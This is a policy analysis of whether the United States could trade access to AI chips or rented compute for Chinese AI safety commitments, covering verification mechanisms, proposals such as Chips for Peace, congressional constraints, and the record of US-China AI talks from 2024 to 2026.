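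The Commerce Department already has the legal means to offer rented compute in return for safety commitments, by granting licences under the remote-access rule for a year at a time. But a Chinese developer can train a model during that year and keep it after the licence expires. The compute provider could keep the model's weights inside the data centre, but few Chinese developers would accept that, particularly those that publish their weights. If the licence covered only running models, the developer would keep less when it expired.

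Delivering chips in small instalments fits Fearon's model well, and small deliveries gave Washington some leverage over China in the satellite trade of the 1990s. If chips lose 35% of their relative value a year, a yearly delivery worth about 0.05 would keep the shift at 0.15. If the United States then stopped, the shift would fall to about 0.10 after one year and 0.06 after two. That is slower than cutting off a tenant but much better than a permanent loss. But the delivery that completes a cluster large enough to train a leading model may be worth far more than the ones before it, which is the same problem as with the mountain pass.

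A chip deal could borrow snapback, the automatic return of sanctions, from the Iran deal by using licences that expire every three months unless someone confirms that China is complying. China would have little protection against an invented violation if Washington decided alone, but if China had a veto, the controls may never return. Either way, an expired licence would stop only future deliveries.

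To monitor or restrict chips already delivered, Washington would need some control over the hardware. Belfield describes several possibilities. One is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which shows roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 km of the sender. A chip could also need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working at full speed, which would make a sold chip much like a rented one. Another possibility is for several governments to each hold part of the code that starts a large training run, so that each has a veto.

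Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed such methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, for instance by having another computer answer for it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and very slow links to anything outside it. The slow links could carry the text a model writes for its users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and physical access to the chips to check that nobody had added faster links.

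Limited connections would make the shift in power smaller and easier to reverse. If chips like these moved 0.05 a year to China instead of 0.15, the United States would lose 0.45 instead of 1.35 even if the shift were permanent. The chips would still let China serve more users and run more AI researchers. Scher and Thiergart also note that future agreements may have to cover running models and the further training that follows the first large run, both of which these limits would restrict less.

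All these methods protect the United States better than they protect China. A Chinese company whose chips needed an American certificate could lose the use of them overnight in a crisis over Taiwan, even if China had kept every promise about AI safety. Shared control over the certificates would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder for Washington to switch the chips off if China had cheated.

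### Proposals for a trade

The best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), is modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. It suggests that the United States and its allies form a group whose members commit to regulating their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undermining the rules. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to leading chips and AI models.

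O'Keefe recognises the commitment problem and warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. The forms of benefit sharing he lists carry very different risks. A group can cut off a member's reserved computing capacity or subsidised access to an AI model, but it can't take back weights or engineers' skills. It can't take back cash either, though cash does less for a country's AI if no one will sell it chips.

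O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He considers it mainly because a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken a group that excluded China. But once China had such an industry, it would no longer need the group's chips, so access to them would give it little reason to accept the rules. If the group wants to trade chips for China's agreement, it should make the offer while China is still short of them.

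Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify countries' AI regulation, and only certified countries could import large numbers of leading chips. Belfield would build this up in stages:

- Each chip would get an identity number in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
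- Each owner would have to record any transfer, and random audits would catch missing chips. The last recorded owner would be responsible for a chip that disappeared.
- New chips would include security features such as location checks.
- Members would then withhold chips from countries without certification.

Belfield presents the agreement as fairer to China than the present controls, because China could regain access to chips by meeting the standards. Yet he also writes that the agreement would "continue and deepen" a situation in which China cannot compete at the frontier. These aims are hard to reconcile. The agreement could reward China for safety if certification would get it leading chips. But if the members intend to keep China behind whatever it does, China would have no more assurance than under the existing ban that improving safety would restore its access.

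Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also want a deal with China but do not propose offering chips in exchange. They think export controls have only delayed China in getting very powerful AI. They would instead offer reassurance that the United States does not intend to use AI to threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. This would give China no additional compute, but Beijing would have trouble checking that the reassurance was true. Brundage and Werner would verify the safety commitments by tracking compute, following the model of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

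Safety cooperation can make a rival stronger even when it involves no chips. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more helpful or more loyal to the Communist Party. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. RAND recommends that the United States focus on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, where China has practical experience to share.

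RAND compares this with permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the danger of an accidental or rogue launch. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would feel safe keeping its weapons at higher readiness. The Chinese army might likewise use a safer Chinese model in a weapon it would otherwise have considered too unreliable.

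Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts some of that risk. He thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. But he rejects trading looser chip controls for safety work. Making AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve new problems, he argues, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

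This is a strong objection to trading chips for China "taking safety seriously", but a weaker one to trading them for specific actions. A government doesn't have to care about AI safety to admit inspectors on an agreed date or to stop a company from publishing a model. Schelling drew the same distinction between demanding better grades and demanding something that both sides can see.

### What inspectors could check

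Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement very soon if they had to, but mostly by old-fashioned means. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could interview staff, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Most of the more technical methods need years of development. One of the quicker ones, a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips to monitor their work, might take less than two years to design and test.

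Counting chips is much easier than establishing what they are used for. One way to check their use is for a data centre to record its work and let inspectors repeat samples of it on computers that both countries trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden model would take 100 million chip-hours to train. If inspectors can account for 90% of the site's work, about 88 million chip-hours are left, too few to train the model. But two such sites would leave about 175 million, which is enough, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several places. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret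 buildings.

Better training methods make inspection harder every year. If methods become three times as efficient, the same model will take only 33 million chip-hours, and inspectors will have to account for more than 96% of each site's work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the legal limit whenever a new model matches an older one's abilities with less compute. Each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection and could cause a new dispute between the two governments.

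A more basic obstacle is monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. Information that proves compliance can also reveal other military capabilities or provide a list of targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

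This problem is severe for AI data centres. If inspectors counted chips, Washington would learn how much compute China has and where it is, which would be useful for planning sabotage. Checking what the chips do could expose Chinese training methods, or American ones if the inspections went both ways. Pauly warns that what inspectors learned could also prompt new demands. Unlike rented compute, this information can't be withdrawn when the deal ends, so inspections create a commitment problem of their own.

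Some technical methods are meant to escape this trade-off. For example, two countries could test a model for dangerous abilities inside a sealed part of a chip that runs only software both have approved. The testers would see the results but not the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. The testers would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer actually used.

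Countries do sometimes accept intrusive inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can give rivals a chance to reach an agreement. Those that expected each other to cheat may risk one with thorough inspections, while those that already had an informal understanding tend to write it down with little monitoring. The United States and China would mostly expect each other to cheat on a training limit, so they would probably need thorough inspections.

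Chips would be easier to trade for a commitment that outsiders can observe without entering Chinese data centres. For example, China might promise that its developers will not publish the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities, in return for rented compute that Washington renews every three months. The two countries would still have to agree on which abilities were dangerous. The main weakness is that nobody can recall published weights, so cutting off the compute would punish a violation without undoing it. A limit on training would be much harder to negotiate, because China would want more in return and Washington would want to see far more of what went on inside the data centres.

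### Who in Washington could promise relief

The United States has a commitment problem too. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons that governments can't commit themselves to future bargains. For now the president controls most of the chip restrictions, because the Commerce Department can change its rules without a vote in Congress. A president can therefore ease them quickly, but can also stop sales quickly, as Beijing saw with the H20.

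Several bills would reduce this freedom:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment for making chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set standards for security features on chips, according to a draft published by the House Rules Committee (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

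The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July the committee had advanced versions of all three bills. Senators were expected to add them to the annual defence policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The chip measures can become law this way only if the final text passed by both chambers includes them.

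Other measures show how little Congress supports selling China more chips. In October 2025 the Senate passed a requirement that chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, as Bloomberg Government (*Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China*, 2025) reported. The Commerce Department put a similar condition in its H200 rule three months later. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

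A congressional veto could prevent a deal even if Beijing trusted the president. In the earlier example of a training limit, China should accept only if the probability that the ban stays despite its compliance is below 0.4. If there is a 90% chance that the president keeps the promise to lift the ban, the probability that it stays is 0.1, and China should sign. If there is also a 40% chance that Congress blocks the licences, the probability that the ban is lifted falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability that it stays is then 0.46, and China should refuse.

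Legislation could also make American promises more believable. If Congress required the Commerce Department to license a set amount of compute as long as inspectors certified that China was complying, a later president could not cancel the arrangement alone. The Chip Security Act might help with such a deal, since chips that report their location would make it easier to supervise legal sales as well as catch smugglers. But Congress has spent two years trying to tighten the controls, and is unlikely to pass such a law unless it changes its mind about the danger of AI or about China.

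Without Congress, a president can offer only what the Commerce Department can license, and can guarantee it only until the next president takes office in January 2029. Short exchanges, such as three months of compute for three months of testing, work better under that limit than a single large sale, because Beijing does not have to guess who will be president when the United States must deliver its side.

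## What happened when the United States and China talked about AI

No American president has publicly offered China chips in return for a safety commitment, so such an offer is untested. The closest evidence comes from talks the two governments have held. They discussed the dangers of AI at five meetings between May 2024 and November 2026, and they bargained over chips in separate trade talks in 2025.

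| Talks | Chip controls at the time | Agreed on AI | Chips traded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened seven months earlier | Nothing specific | No, though China objected to the controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Unchanged, then tightened 16 days later | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| Trade talks, 2025 | H20 stopped in April, promised again in July | Nothing specific | Yes, apparently for rare earths and trade terms |
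| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 available on licence since January | To hold new AI talks | No sign of it |
| Washington, September 2026 | Much the same | An incident channel and a dialogue | No sign of it |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Humans involved in major military operations, according to Bessent | No sign of it |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, a month after the second round of chip rules. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had told reporters that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips.

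The two governments issued separate statements, and neither announced an agreement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

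These statements fit the Carnegie Endowment's later account that the Chinese delegation hoped to get the controls lifted, and McGuire's view that this is Beijing's main reason for wanting safety talks. But neither statement mentions anything China offered in return. The Geneva meeting is decent evidence that discussion of chips can dominate a meeting about safety. It doesn't show whether China would have made a safety commitment to get chips, because Washington had already ruled out discussing them.

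In August 2024 the two governments spoke of holding a second round of talks, but it did not take place before Biden left office. Biden and Xi did reach one agreement themselves, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The United States had not eased its technology controls to get this agreement. At the same meeting Xi criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for its policy of strict controls on a limited set of technologies.

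The promise was easy for China to make because the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022, and no government appears to want to let a computer start a nuclear war.

On 2 December the United States issued its third round of chip rules, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals used in electronics and weapons. China limited its retaliation to trade and did not withdraw the nuclear statement. That July, by contrast, it had suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan.

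### Rare earths for chips

On 4 April 2025, China followed the metals ban with a similar but larger measure, requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Manufacturers need some of the 17 rare earth metals for the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and many other machines. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths.

Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, presents the licence requirement as retaliation for American chip controls, while Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) presents it as a response to American tariffs. The timing fits the tariff explanation better, since Trump had announced the tariffs two days earlier. Either way, the licences let China withhold supplies that American factories could not quickly replace. Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a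 week that May because it lacked magnets.

By Schelling's standards, China's restrictions on magnet exports were better designed to coerce than the chip controls were. They caused losses within weeks. China could ease them one licence at a time, and its promise to do so was believable because Chinese companies wanted to sell magnets.

Washington and Beijing agreed to a tariff truce in May 2025, but American officials soon complained that China was issuing licences for rare-earth exports too slowly. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In London in June, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions. China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, according to Chinese customs figures.

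In mid-July, after China had started shipping the magnets, the United States promised to allow H20 sales again. Lutnick suggested that the chip was part of the exchange for magnets. If so, American officials had either promised it privately in London or were offering it to keep the shipments coming. Bessent had earlier denied that the chip was part of the exchange.

Beijing did not treat access to the H20 as a valuable gain. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden security flaws, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had insulted Chinese leaders. Schelling's warning about humiliation evidently applies to accepting rewards as well as giving in to threats.

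A larger exchange of trade restrictions followed in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China would review case by case any applications involving advanced chips or AI with possible military uses, so it was now threatening the chip industry's supplies.

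Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended both measures for a year. Ganglani describes the wider truce as one in which Trump lowered tariffs and China agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, buy soybeans again and pause its rare-earth controls. According to the Chinese account, Xi mentioned AI as a promising area for cooperation, but neither side made a safety commitment. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

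The 2025 talks showed that American export controls are negotiable in practice, even those that officials justify on national security grounds, and that China will make real concessions to have them eased. Neither government included AI safety among the issues to be negotiated.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At the time, the H200 chip was available to Chinese companies on licence, and they could still legally rent better chips abroad. American accounts differ on whether chips came up at the meeting. Former officials told Chow that the talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them regardless of what China concedes.

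On 5 August, ahead of the next summit, China tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes these measures as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. Less than seven weeks later, the two governments held their first AI talks since Geneva. As in December 2024, China had retaliated over trade without breaking off discussions of AI.

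The September talks took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI discussion, National Business Daily reported. In Geneva, the foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation, and White House and State Department officials had led the American one. Because the same people now discuss AI incidents and bargain over tariffs and rare earths, it would be easier to trade chips for safety commitments, but it is also easier for either side to hold up the safety talks over a trade dispute.

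The Washington summit ended on 25 September with agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses the term AI.

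The published results include nothing on chips. The Associated Press lists the rest of the package: a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, a two-month extension of the trade truce, continued work on cutting tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods, and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal over the next two years. The White House wording leaves unclear whether the coal figure is for each year or for both together. The White House also said it was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", so nearly a year after Busan, China was still withholding some of what Washington wanted.

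It is unclear what the channel commits anyone to. Berkowitz points out that neither government had said which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. They still had not said by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

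Some of the pressure for a stronger arrangement came from China. Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported what people close to the Chinese negotiators hoped to discuss next. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It wrote that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November, and it suggested three:

- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
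- rules for the incident channel, covering what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to;
- a wider discussion of AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The second item would make reporting over a hotline a duty, with consequences for staying silent. That would be more demanding than anything the two governments have announced, and the list includes no request for chips in return. It comes from a media account, not an official agenda, and Beijing could have raised chips later. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese officials use every conversation about safety to try to get the controls lifted.

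Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The rule and the summit

The Shenzhen meeting is the best test on record, because the United States tightened its controls just before the leaders met. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented compute. The next day, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also said it hoped to resolve the matter through consultation.

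On 18 November Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and that afternoon the two men talked for about an hour.

Bessent announced the military AI agreement on American television the following day. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in two different ways in that interview. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no *major* military operation should start without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to begin an attack.

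The Chinese readout, the government's published summary of the meeting, is even vaguer. In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. He did not mention military decisions. The readout presents this as Xi's view and does not list it among the things the two countries agreed. The one specific agreement in the readout, which also appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The Chinese version does not mention chips, but in it Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

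Xi may have agreed to more in private than his government published, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a military commitment. Human control of AI has been Chinese policy since at least the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so Xi could have repeated it without conceding anything. In either case, the Shenzhen meeting produced less than the Lima meeting, after which both governments published the same promise.

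The new rule did not prevent the agreement on human control, but it can hardly have caused it either. Supporters of denial could point out that the agreement came right after the controls tightened. But on 10 November, six days before the announcement, Bessent had already said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the same plans.

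China was hosting a summit of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, and snubbing its most prominent guest would have spoiled it. Beijing also wanted to extend the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January. A chip rule issued in an ordinary week might therefore have done more damage to the AI talks.

### After Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On November 24, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as set for that month, and proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting since. Washington may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since the US text only required one "by November" and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue.

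If the dialogue was delayed, the remote-access rule is an obvious possible cause, but an overloaded schedule or a disagreement about the agenda would explain the delay just as well. When Beijing suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, it announced the suspension and gave its reason. It has made no similar announcement about AI.

China does not seem to have retaliated openly either. On 1 December its commerce ministry responded to an American warning about the risks of doing business in China with a statement, published by Xinhua, that lists many grievances. They include the remote-access rule, more than 20 measures by the US telecommunications regulator, tighter limits on American investment in China, and Treasury sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up accused of stealing trade secrets. (Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also runs the Treasury.) The ministry told Washington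 to stop but announced no countermeasure.

Two weeks is a short time to wait for retaliation, although China retaliated within one day in December 2024. Beijing has reasons to hold off, because a threat is more useful while the other side can still respond to it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and Washington may still revise the rule after public comments close in January. Beijing can also retaliate without announcing it, by processing rare-earth licences more slowly.

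### Rival explanations

The timing of the agreements shows no consistent link to the tightening or loosening of chip controls. The Lima promise came 13 months after one tightening and just before another. The incident channel came eight months after Washington relaxed its rule on the H200, and the Shenzhen principle came three days after Washington restricted rented compute. The relaxation in January gave China little compute because Beijing was keeping most H200s out, and the retaliation in August suggests that it created little goodwill. This weakens the argument critics of the controls could make that the relaxation made the revival of talks in May possible.

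Other changes between 2024 and 2026 could better explain the revival. AI became much more dangerous, and Lizzi Lee described how Chinese officials began to worry about Anthropic's Mythos within about a month of its appearance. The Busan truce ended a trade war that would have made almost any cooperation awkward. Both leaders also wanted their summits to produce visible results. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, rather than AI and chips. The same reasoning applies within AI, where a hotline is easier to announce than an inspection.

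Bessent's explanation, that China talks because the United States is ahead, may also be right. It would be more convincing if China had made more demanding promises as its shortage of compute grew, but a channel without published rules is not obviously a bigger concession than the nuclear statement.

This record is consistent with both the view that denying China chips helps agreement and the view that it prevents it, because commitments that require little of China are a poor test of either. China would have reason to sign a hotline agreement whatever it expected to happen to the chip ban. Only a commitment otherwise against China's interests would show whether the promise of relief from the ban, or the fear that it would continue, had any influence.

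The record contains no commitment that required either government to give something up. This is only weak evidence against denial, even though the controls have been in force for four years, because there have been only a handful of meetings. Suppose each meeting has a 10% chance of producing such a commitment if denial helps, and a 5% chance if it hurts. The chance that five meetings produce none is then 59% if denial helps and 77% if it hurts. Someone who began undecided between the two should now put about 57% on the view that denial hurts. Reaching 90% would take roughly 40 meetings without such a commitment. Even that assumes the meetings are independent, but the same few people keep returning with the same disputes.

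A simpler explanation is that neither government seems to have proposed exchanging chips for limits on AI. Washington has not publicly asked for a limit on training or for inspections of Chinese data centres, and Trump has been reluctant to restrict American developers. Beijing has not publicly offered to accept such limits in exchange for chips. The lack of a deal therefore does not show that China refused one.

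The exchanges of 2025 may be one reason why. China learned then that it could get American controls suspended by restricting rare earth exports, which loses it some sales but doesn't limit its AI. If Beijing wants the remote-access rule softened before the truce expires, it can offer rare earth supplies, which Washington has already accepted in exchange for suspending controls. A safety commitment would become the better offer only if American officials began to want one more than they want rare earth magnets.
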